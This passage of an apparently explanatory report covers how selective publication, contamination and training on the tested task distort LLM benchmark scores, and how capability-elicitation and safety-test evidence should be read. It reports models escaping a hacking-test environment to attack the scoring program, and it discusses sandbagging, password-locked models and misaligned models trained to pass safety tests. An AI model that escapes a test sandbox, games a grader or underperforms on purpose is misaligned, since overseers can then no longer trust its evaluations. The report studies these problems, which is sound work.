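Choosing which scores to publish can distort a leaderboard even if no developer adapts a model to earlier scores. On the public site Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns these votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, reports that the site let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

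In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a lead of that size means winning about 64% of comparisons. Singh and colleagues also submitted their own variants to the real site and found that a provider could gain an advantage even when the variants were identical or nearly identical.

Choosing the best of ten different variants for a leaderboard also tends to select a better model, so part of the gain in score may be real. The size of the simulated gain, 100 points, supports this. If the ten variants were equally good, the best score would be too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average, so luck alone would add 100 points only if each score had a standard error of about 65. But a reader who sees only the published score can't tell how much of it is luck.

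Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden variants a provider could have tested before its published lead is no longer statistically significant. A lead of about 1.6 standard errors is significant at the 5% level if the provider tested only the model it submitted, but the lead must be about 2.9 standard errors if that model was the best of 27 unrelated variants. Variants of one model make many of the same mistakes, so in the cases Yang and Chen examine, 27 of them are equivalent to only 5 to 19 unrelated ones, and the required lead is about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors.

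Similarity between models offers less protection against overfitting to the test set when a leaderboard averages several benchmarks. Yang and Chen compared five variants of a small model on GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems, and MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The correlation between variants was about 0.90 across all questions but only 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores. The average gives both benchmarks equal weight, so 91% of its random variation came from the much smaller GSM8K, where the variants agreed much less.

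Yang and Chen then checked 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if nobody had tested hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

### Rankings and absolute levels

A reused test set most safely supports the claim that one model is better than another by a wide margin on a single task. Such differences on ImageNet held up after years of reuse. A claim that the fifth-place model is better than the sixth usually has little support even before the test set is reused.

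How well an absolute score predicts performance on new questions depends on where those questions come from. The Kaggle results suggest that ordinary reuse leaves a score close to what the model would get on unused questions from the same pool. The score can still be far too high for questions collected separately, as it was for the rebuilt ImageNet set, and a fresh test set from the original pool would not have shown this.

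A test that ranks models correctly may still be inadequate for safety decisions, because the decision to release a model often depends on its absolute rate of harmful answers. Suppose a developer requires a rate below 2%, and two models score 1% and 3% on the test. If both rates are three times as high on requests from real users, the first model is still safer, but its actual rate of 3% fails the requirement.

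## Test questions that end up in the training data

Developers who reuse a test set slowly leak information about the answers into their models through scores. Contamination, where the training data contains the test questions or close copies of them, leaks this information much faster.

### How test items reach a model

Developers who search their training data for copies of public benchmarks can still miss them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They found that the reinforcement learning data contained, word for word, at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the Olmo team reports scores. The team has since fixed the error.

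Test questions can enter the training data as paraphrases or translations, and *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) notes that text matching does not easily catch translations. Developers also build new data sets out of old benchmarks, and *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the routes that leave no matching string. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that removing the original question can leave behind fragments of its solution, discussions of it, or synthetic examples that still point to the answer.

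Spiesberger and colleagues go further and count "semantic duplicates", training examples from which a model could learn enough to solve a test item, even if the wording is different. For example, one problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the Olmo data contain a different program that does this. By this standard, every MBPP problem has a duplicate in the data, as do 76% of the problems in a test set from the programming contest site CodeForces. But flattening a list is a standard exercise, so many of these duplicates probably didn't come from the benchmark.

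Finally, a model with internet access can look up the answers during the test, even if its training data were clean.

### Five types, sorted by the countermeasure they defeat

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) uses "contamination" more broadly, for any route by which information about the answers lets a model answer without using the ability being tested. It groups these routes according to which precautions fail to block them.

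| Type | What reaches the model | Example | What fails to stop it | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item, in any form | A crawl collects a public benchmark, or a translation of it | Matching text, if someone has reworded the item | Keeping the items private |
| Derivative | The source behind the item | A private genetics test draws on published case reports | Keeping the items private | Controlling where items come from |
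| Temporal | The outcome the item asks about | A model "predicts" a disease gene that researchers had found before its training ended | Controlling where items come from | Asking about things still unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | The pattern of the items | A model solves new word problems but fails if someone changes the names or numbers | Writing new items after training ended | Altering items in ways that should not matter |
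| Acquired | The answer, during the test | An agent finds the benchmark's answers on the web | Every precaution about training data | Isolating the test and reading the transcripts |

Paraphrases and translations count as direct contamination because keeping the original test item private would have prevented them. The scheme's main point is that private test sets don't prevent the other four types.

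Acquired contamination can occur without a web search. A coding task may include the project's version history, which already contains the fix. In an extreme case in July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability broke out of the test environment and into outside systems. OpenAI first said the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators found that the attack targeted the scoring program. Angulo and colleagues treat the incident only as proof that isolation can fail. Because acquired contamination depends on what a model did in a particular run, a benchmark's builders can't certify that their benchmark is free of it.

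Distributional contamination is the loosest use of the term. A model that has practised thousands of word problems has seen the pattern, just as a good pupil has. Angulo and colleagues accept that whether this counts as contamination depends on what the score is meant to show. They ask evaluators to choose harmless changes before scoring, such as new names and numbers, and to report scores on both the original and altered versions. Developers can also create this familiarity deliberately by training on similar tasks.

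The scheme is new and hard to apply. Two outside coders often disagreed, particularly about acquired contamination, where many disagreements were over whether the category applied at all. None of the 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports in the final analysis addressed all five types of contamination.

### Methods of detection

The oldest method is to search the training data for word sequences from the test. OpenAI looked for shared sequences of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Only people with access to the training data can do this, and it misses reworded questions. Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on the semantic duplicates they had found. The best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. Together, the filters removed only 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

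Membership inference works from the model instead. Models tend to give higher probability to text they trained on, so an investigator can compute the average log-probability of a test item x with c characters,

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

and treat a suspiciously high value as a sign of exposure. But predictable text also scores high, whether or not the model has seen it. *BenchChecker* (2026), which proposes a detector for bug-fixing benchmarks that needs only a model's text output, points out that methods based on these probabilities can't be applied directly to closed models. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried existing detectors on realistic cases, with small benchmarks and models that had gone through several stages of training. They solved 201 of 335 detection problems, or 60%.

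An investigator can also give the model part of an item and see whether it completes the rest. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026), for example, supplies a whole mathematics problem and the first quarter of its solution. If a model reproduces a long and distinctive text, that is strong evidence that it has seen the text before, because a model that hadn't would almost certainly fail. Failure to reproduce the text is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen it, since a model may have learned from a text it cannot recite.

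The remaining method compares scores on the old questions with scores on new ones. It needs no access to the training data or to probabilities. Unlike the other methods, it measures how contamination affects the score. However, the new questions may be harder, which would also lower scores. The comparison also misses distributional contamination, because a model that has learned the pattern does well on both sets. *EvalSafetyGap* concludes that no single method covers every type of contamination.

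### GSM1k, a new twin for an old test

OpenAI published the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a matching set that people wrote without using language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples and aimed for a set number of solution steps. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem whose answers differed. They removed more problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205 of the original 2,108.

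Three checks suggest that GSM1k closely matches GSM8K. Annotators asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models trained only on data from before 2021, each did about equally well on both sets. This last check is weak because the models solve few problems in either set, which makes a small difference in difficulty hard to detect.

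The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8%. Most of the Phi and Mistral models scored lower on GSM1k, whatever their size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Chance can explain a small drop in a single model's score. If its true accuracy is 80% on both sets, its scores on GSM1k's 1,205 problems and GSM8K's 1,319 test problems will often differ by up to 3 percentage points.

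Zhang and colleagues doubt that leaked questions explain the whole drop. Models that gave GSM8K problems a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest. One version of Mixtral-8x22B gave the problems the lowest probability of any model tested and another gave them the highest, yet the two had similar drops. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave the problems a fairly low probability. Its makers trained it with a grader that had learned from synthetic solution steps, and the researchers suspect that information about GSM8K's solutions leaked this way. Developers may also have collected similar problems as training data, or chosen checkpoints by their GSM8K scores.

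Test questions in the training data don't always inflate a model's score. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their published training data but showed almost no drop in accuracy on the new problems. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, so its GSM8K score exaggerated an ability it did have.

### Inserting test questions on purpose

Comparisons such as GSM1k can't establish how a leaked question affects a model, because nobody controlled the leak. Other researchers put test questions into the training data themselves and measure the effect.

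Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, pooled questions from seven multiple-choice and sentence-completion benchmarks and divided them into subsets. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training data and inserted each of the others between 4 and 144 times, at random positions. Each subset had the same mix of benchmarks, so a difference in accuracy between subsets should come from how often their questions were inserted. The models below were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount recommended by a rule of thumb called the Chinchilla scaling law.

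| Parameters | Never inserted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies of each question raised the largest model's score by more than 15 points. Further training can erase this gain, and many recent models train on ten or more times the recommended amount of data. In one run, Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions early and then continued training on new text for five times the recommended amount. The small model's advantage disappeared, even for questions it had seen 144 times. When the later training repeated the same text instead, part of the advantage remained. Questions spread evenly over the run had a stronger effect than questions concentrated near the end, which is worrying because copies in shuffled web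 text are likely to be spread out.

The researchers also tested OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, by inserting four benchmarks four times each into the training data of a partly trained version. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, though about 2 points remained on two of the benchmarks. A replication in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found strong forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after five times the recommended amount of further training.

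Part of the explanation is weight decay, a routine procedure that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. With learning rate γ and decay setting λ, an earlier update keeps a share

(1 − γλ)ᵀ

of its original weight after T more steps. For γ = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and 100,000 steps, this share is about 5%. In their experiments, Bordt and colleagues found that models forgot even faster than that. They estimate that Meta's Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data, though they call this a heuristic analysis. Forgetting offers no protection against leaks at the end of training, and the ZebraLogic puzzles were in Olmo's reinforcement learning data, which the model trains on last.

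Contamination has a different effect on tests that require the model to write out a solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained separate small models on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Models trained on up to 10 copies scored about as badly as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum. The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised the solutions. But even a single copy raised the probability the model assigned to the solutions, so a detector could find exposure that had no effect on the score.

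These models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve hardly any competition problems before training, so they had little ability for the solutions to build on. A stronger model may learn something from a leaked question. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model had not seen. It stayed flat on a related benchmark of detective stories, but the model scored close to chance there, so a modest improvement in general reasoning might not have shown up. Some of the 20-point gain may also have come from worked reasoning in the training material, written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5.

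### Leaked fixes and faulty tests in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed. Its own fix is accepted if the program then passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported two defects, one that raises scores and one that lowers them.

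Some problems are faulty. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In one, the tests call a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Such flaws make a model look worse than it is. The 59.4% can't be extended to all 500 problems, because OpenAI examined only those that o3 did not solve consistently. Choosing problems this way is more likely to find tests that reject correct fixes than tests that accept wrong ones.

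The benchmark is also contaminated. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each problem and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced original fixes or exact wording from some problems. Claude quoted a programmer's comment from the changed lines word for word, and Gemini gave a fix with its line numbers when given only the problem's identification number. These results show that the models were exposed to some of this material in training, but not how much of the best score at the time, 80.9%, depended on it. Much of the benchmark is what Angulo and colleagues call derivative. The fixes are public in the projects' own histories, so keeping the benchmark private would not have prevented the leak.

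The two defects also interact. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software introduced that parameter. A capable model may be able to solve a sound problem without a leak, but here the leak supplied information that the model could not have worked out through skill. *SWE-bench Verified*, the research institute Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, now carries the label "Flawed".

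OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its questioning had found fewer and milder leaks, none of them a complete fix. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 because some problems were faulty, not because of contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public problems for closer review. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

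The best pass rate on those 731 problems was 80.3%, higher than the share that either review judged sound. The model with that score must therefore have passed broken problems amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark, or at least 14.4% by the engineers' count. Lax tests that accept incomplete fixes explain some of these passes, but reviewers named them as the main fault in only 4.1% to 9.4% of all problems. To pass the other broken problems, the model must have met requirements that the description omitted or misstated. A pass rate alone can't show whether it inferred, guessed or remembered them.

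### What a contaminated score still supports

A contaminated score can still set a lower limit on a model's accuracy. Let S be the score and c the share of questions the model may have seen. Even if it answered all of those from memory, then

accuracy on the other questions ≥ (S − c) / (1 − c)

If a model scores 90% on a benchmark and 20% of the questions were exposed, it must have scored at least 87.5% on the rest. With 60% exposed, that minimum falls to 75%, and with all of them exposed there is no minimum. The calculation requires a credible maximum for c, the share of questions exposed. That maximum is hard to give if semantic duplicates count as exposure, and for MBPP c would then be 100%.

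Contamination casts less doubt on low scores. A model that fails questions it has probably seen is unlikely to do better on new ones, so contamination strengthens the case that it lacks the ability, provided the questions are sound.

Comparing a model's accuracy on leaked and unleaked questions from the same benchmark can overstate the effect of the leak, because the leaked questions may be easier. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates in the training data, so a model would do better on the leaked problems even if the leak had no effect.

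A drop on new questions has the same weakness, because the new questions may be harder. Models did worse on the rebuilt ImageNet test set even though nobody had trained them on the old one. To separate the two causes, an evaluator needs a second model, B, that can't have seen the old questions and is about as able as the suspect model A:

effect of exposure ≈ (A's old score − A's new score) − (B's old score − B's new score)

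Suppose model A may have seen a benchmark's questions in training and model B has not, and both are tested on the original questions and on a new set. If A falls from 80% to 72% and B from 78% to 73%, then harder questions account for 5 of A's 8 points, and exposure can explain only the other 3. B must be of similar ability to A, because a model that fails nearly every question has little room to fall. Suitable comparison models are becoming rare for old benchmarks, since any recent model may have seen the questions.

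The comparison must also hold several other things fixed:

- The two sets of questions should match in topic, format, length and the age of the knowledge they require.
- They should contain the same share of faulty questions. If a new coding benchmark has more tests that reject correct fixes, every model's score will drop.
- Each model should get the same prompts and number of attempts on both sets, with the same randomness in choosing its words. In the MATH experiment, raising this randomness from zero to a common setting roughly halved the scores of models with little contamination but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40.
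- The scoring must be equally accurate on both sets. Schaeffer and colleagues discovered that a widely used program had been marking about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions as wrong.

Random assignment removes most of these difficulties. A benchmark's builders can write all the questions, publish a random half and keep the rest private, so that the halves differ only by chance. If a model does much better on the published half, it probably saw those questions in training. But this comparison detects only what the model learned about particular questions. In the MuSR experiment, training on one half raised accuracy just as much on the other, so comparing the halves would have shown no contamination.

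## Training on the tested task on purpose

Developers often deliberately train models on the tested task. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) don't regard this practice as cheating and distinguish it from training on the test questions. Developers want models that answer questions well, and practice at answering questions is an obvious way to get them.

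Developers tailor training data to tested tasks in several ways. The makers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 added instruction data, which pairs requests with good responses, to pretraining. StableLM 2's makers rewrote some pretraining text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the mixture of pretraining data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by trying different mixtures and comparing benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and by default keeps only the top tenth of the text.

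Developers can train a model on the tested task and still keep the test questions out of the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks for an agent that works in a computer terminal for copies or close paraphrases of 3,251 test items. Removing any overlap would guard against memorised answers, but the agent would still get practice at terminal work, the skill measured by Terminal-Bench, one of the benchmarks in the comparison.

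*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) points out that psychologists who test animals have to consider an animal's earlier training and its familiarity with the experimental set-up before they credit it with an ability. Benchmark users rarely know either of these things about a language model.

### Newer and older models, before and after equal practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU and the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention practices like these at about that time. Larger models trained on more text usually score higher, so the researchers allowed for pretraining compute C, the number of arithmetic operations that pretraining took. They fitted the equation

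A = α max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy starts to rise above guessing once log C reaches cₑ, and α is how steeply it rises from there. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

The newer models led the older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material: about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. This reduced the lead to half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. The older models improved a lot, some of them from the level of guessing, and the newer models improved much less. We'd expect this if the newer models had already trained on similar material.

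The results suggest that this much fine-tuning did not erase real differences between models along with differences in how much they had practiced the task. Models trained with more compute still did better, and the fitted equation explained more of the variation in accuracy after the fine-tuning than before (99% against 94% on MMLU, and 96% against 90% on GSM8K). The researchers also recreated the lead artificially by fine-tuning copies of older models, which then beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When they gave originals and copies the same further training, the lead fell to 0.6 points.

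Leaked questions could also explain the newer models' lead, so the researchers tested this with two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Evaluators usually score these by checking which of four completions a model finds most probable, without showing it the list of options. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the options, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12 and 11 points on the same questions. Memorised answers would not explain why the lead depended on the format. Removing the list of options from MMLU cut the newer models' lead there to less than a point. Much of their advantage on this test of knowledge therefore came from skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

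I find it harder to discount the GSM8K scores in the same way. A model that learned school arithmetic from practice problems can still do school arithmetic, which is what most people take the score to mean. But the practice does undermine the claim that the newer models have better designs or general training.

Training on the tested task also distorts comparisons between developers. Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing, but after equal training on the task all three families followed similar trends. The apparent improvement since November 2023 in accuracy at a given amount of training compute shrank to about a sixth of its original size. Newer models can still be cheaper to run, however. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which took similar compute to train but is far more expensive to run.

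### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models perform no better than chance and performance suddenly starts to improve in larger ones. Emergence worries people who study dangerous abilities, because tests on small models would give no warning.

On MMLU, the older models began to beat guessing at around 10²² training operations, about the compute used to train Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model. After further training on 64,000 practice examples each, they began to beat guessing at around 6 × 10²⁰, about the compute used for the 410-million-parameter model. Compute also predicted accuracy better after this further training. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 95% of the variation, up from 63%.

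Some researchers had blamed emergence on all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for coming closer to the right answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that MMLU performance still improved sharply when they used a smoother measure, but improved gradually when they dropped the multiple-choice format. Small models apparently had some of the knowledge but could not yet express it by picking a letter. A developer who has suitable data and wants early warning of an ability could therefore fine-tune small models on the task first.

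### The same training for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the tested task to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is more than 2,300 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers didn't ban the practice, and it became common. The researchers propose giving every language model the same preparation before the test.

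Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 models, and checked whether the benchmarks now ranked the models more alike. Their measure was Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

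The rank correlation τ is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models identically and −1 when their rankings are reversed. The average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52 without the extra training and 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks disagreed on the order of about 24% of model pairs on average without the training and about 12% with it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

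The equal training also changed what some benchmarks seem to measure. Two tests of the same ability should correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of other abilities. Without equal training, the τ between the two mathematics benchmarks was 0.55, lower than their average of 0.64 with commonsense reasoning benchmarks. With equal training, it was 0.84, and their average with any other group was at most 0.77. The language-understanding benchmarks, even after equal training, correlated about as well with question-answering benchmarks (0.76) as with each other (0.75). A single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores after equal training, so most of these benchmarks may be measuring much the same thing.

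The agreement may be somewhat lower for benchmarks in general, because Zhang and colleagues excluded six benchmarks with anomalies in the fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. They also tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters. Their rankings describe how well a model does after somebody has adapted it to a task, so a company that plans to use a model as it comes needs the ordinary score. In one version of the abstract, Zhang and colleagues recommend equal training as a default part of benchmarking, while in the conference version they present it as a complement to direct testing.

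Equal training requires suitable material, and many benchmarks have none. The choice of material also matters. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from one source or another, and its score on a set of 500 competition problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. They propose a method that needs only one example with a known answer:

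1. The model practises on that example with reinforcement learning, which teaches it the format.
2. It then answers each benchmark question several times.
3. The algorithm treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the model for giving it.

The method trains on the test questions without their answers. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the competition problems and tested them on the other half, where the models did almost as well.

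They then used the method to re-examine models that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. Variants of one 7-billion-parameter model had beaten the original by an average of 27 points, but the gap nearly vanished after the original and its variants all went through the same practice. Models trained on the outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent lead, so some fine-tuning had added more than familiarity with the task. The 27-point figure came from the researchers' own papers, so part of that gap may reflect differences in how they ran their tests. But the practice gave the original model almost no information about correct answers, so its earlier low scores must have greatly understated what it could do.

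### Failure after training as evidence of inability

A low score from an untrained model is therefore weak evidence that it lacks an ability. This matters for safety because, as *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) observes, the case for releasing a model increasingly rests on tests showing that it can't do something dangerous. A model can fail such a test because it refuses to help, because the task is unfamiliar, or because it is sandbagging, which means performing below its ability. If the developer trains the model hard on the dangerous task and it still fails, these explanations become less likely. The argument runs as follows:

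1. If the ability were within reach of this training, the training would have brought it out.
2. The model still failed after the training.
3. So the ability was not within reach of this training.

The weak step is the first. Let q be the probability that the training would have produced a pass if the ability had been within reach, and suppose that a model without the ability always fails. The failure then favours inability by a likelihood ratio of

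1 / (1 − q)

The ratio is 20 if q is 0.95 but only 2.5 if q is 0.6. In Mayo's terms, q is the severity with which the claim of inability passes. A developer can't determine q from the score, because either a lack of ability or poor training can produce a zero.

Training can fail because there are too few examples or because they differ too much from the task. Reinforcement learning that rewards only successes also can't improve a model that never succeeds. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) adds that fine-tuning doesn't help to estimate what a model would gain from tools, from a scaffold (software that lets it work through a task in many steps) or from a very large training run that teaches it something new. A claim of inability should therefore specify the training, tools and budget it assumes.

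Researchers can learn something about q by planting an ability and trying to find it. They train a model to do well only when the prompt contains a password, then see whether fine-tuning recovers the ability without the password. Because the ability is known to be there, any failure to recover it is a failure of the method. *Reference-Grafting* cites earlier work that recommended fine-tuning on the basis of such tests. It also reports that changing a model's internal signals while it runs, without altering its parameters, worked equally well on 11 password-locked models. A developer could use this method as a second check when fine-tuning finds nothing.

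Researchers plant abilities in these experiments because they know of few natural cases where prompting missed an ability the model had. This may make q look too high, since an ability hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than one that no prompt has ever brought out.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI applied this reasoning in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and train it further, so tests of the released version don't show what an attacker could turn it into. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means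 to build such a model from scratch.

On one biology test, the model scored zero before this training because it refused to answer. Afterwards it beat the approximate score of human experts, so a developer who had taken the zero as inability would have been badly wrong. On tests of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the model remained below the experts even after the researchers added training data aimed at that weakness. This failure is much better evidence of inability. In cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on easier challenges and held back the professional ones for testing. Its score on the professional challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Without hints, it also failed every simulated network attack. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of its cybersecurity failures to general weaknesses such as poor time management.

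Wallace and colleagues compared the trained model with OpenAI's o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High", its threshold for abilities that would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. The trained model was weaker than o3 overall, and in biology it was about as good as the best open-weight models or slightly better. They concluded that the release might add a little to the biological abilities available in open models but would not significantly advance them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group found that the model had not reached High in either area even after this training.

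The rival open-weight models had no such training. This makes the conclusion more cautious, because equal training would probably have reduced the amount that gpt-oss seemed to add, although on a leaderboard the difference would give gpt-oss an unfair advantage. The comparison doesn't show how large the absolute risk is. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding little, could still move open models past the threshold.

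The researchers also give reasons to doubt that they had found the model's limits. Their training sets were small and left out some skills, their tools were simple, and they did not try further pretraining. The model card describes the cybersecurity results as probable lower bounds. I read the study as good evidence of what a well-funded attacker could have achieved with these methods in 2025, and weaker evidence of what later methods might achieve.

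Three outside reviewers made 22 recommendations on an early draft, and OpenAI acted on 11. One reviewer was METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Several of the 17 recommendations in METR (2025) are directly relevant to this report's question. METR asked for training data closer to the test of laboratory procedures, and OpenAI added some. METR also asked which failures were refusals and which reflected a lack of ability, and OpenAI reported results that helped separate the two. OpenAI declined a recommendation to use stronger scaffolding in all the tests because it expected little further gain.

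METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology but did not share them. Outsiders therefore can't check how far below High the model was, or whether OpenAI had fixed the threshold before it saw the results. The review was also narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, considered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

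### Four kinds of claim

Training on the tested task generally makes a pass weaker evidence and a failure stronger evidence.

| Claim | Result that supports it | Effect of training on the tested task | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model **can** do this and related tasks | A high score | Weakens the evidence | Practice could produce the score without the wider ability, though the score still shows that the trained model can do the tested task |
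| The model **cannot** do this | A low score | Strengthens the evidence | Refusal and unfamiliarity become less likely explanations, provided the training would have worked |
| The model **will** behave well in use, for example by admitting mistakes | Good behaviour in the test | Weakens the evidence | The model may have learned the behaviour only for situations like the test |
| The model **will not** do harm in use, for example by blackmailing someone | No harmful behaviour in the test | Weakens the evidence | A model that avoids the harm only in scenarios like these would pass as well |

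## Safety tests used for training and safety tests held back

A developer with a good safety test can train her models to pass it, or she can hold it back until training is over and discard any model that fails. Either way she ends up with a model that passes, but the pass may be far better evidence of safety if she held the test back.

### Discarding failures and training them away

Alignment researchers have used a hypothetical example to argue about this choice. A developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that reliably pursues the goals its developers intended. Only 10% of the ideas produce an aligned model. She also has a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass.

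Suppose she holds the test back. She picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it. If the model fails, she discards it and tries another idea. Of every 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass, while 900 are misaligned and 90 of those pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18% of all models pass, she has to train between five and six models on average to get one that passes.

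Now suppose she trains on the test by adding a penalty for failing it to the training objective. The example assumes that for every misaligned model that fails, there is another with almost the same parameters that is just as misaligned but passes. Training changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the penalty, so it will probably turn a misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes. Nearly all her models then pass, and a passing model has about a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as if she had no test.

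The 50% follows from Bayes' rule if the example's numbers are right and each attempt is independent of the others. The 10% is only a judgement about how training would behave. The example's assumptions don't determine which path training takes through the possible models, as its author admits.

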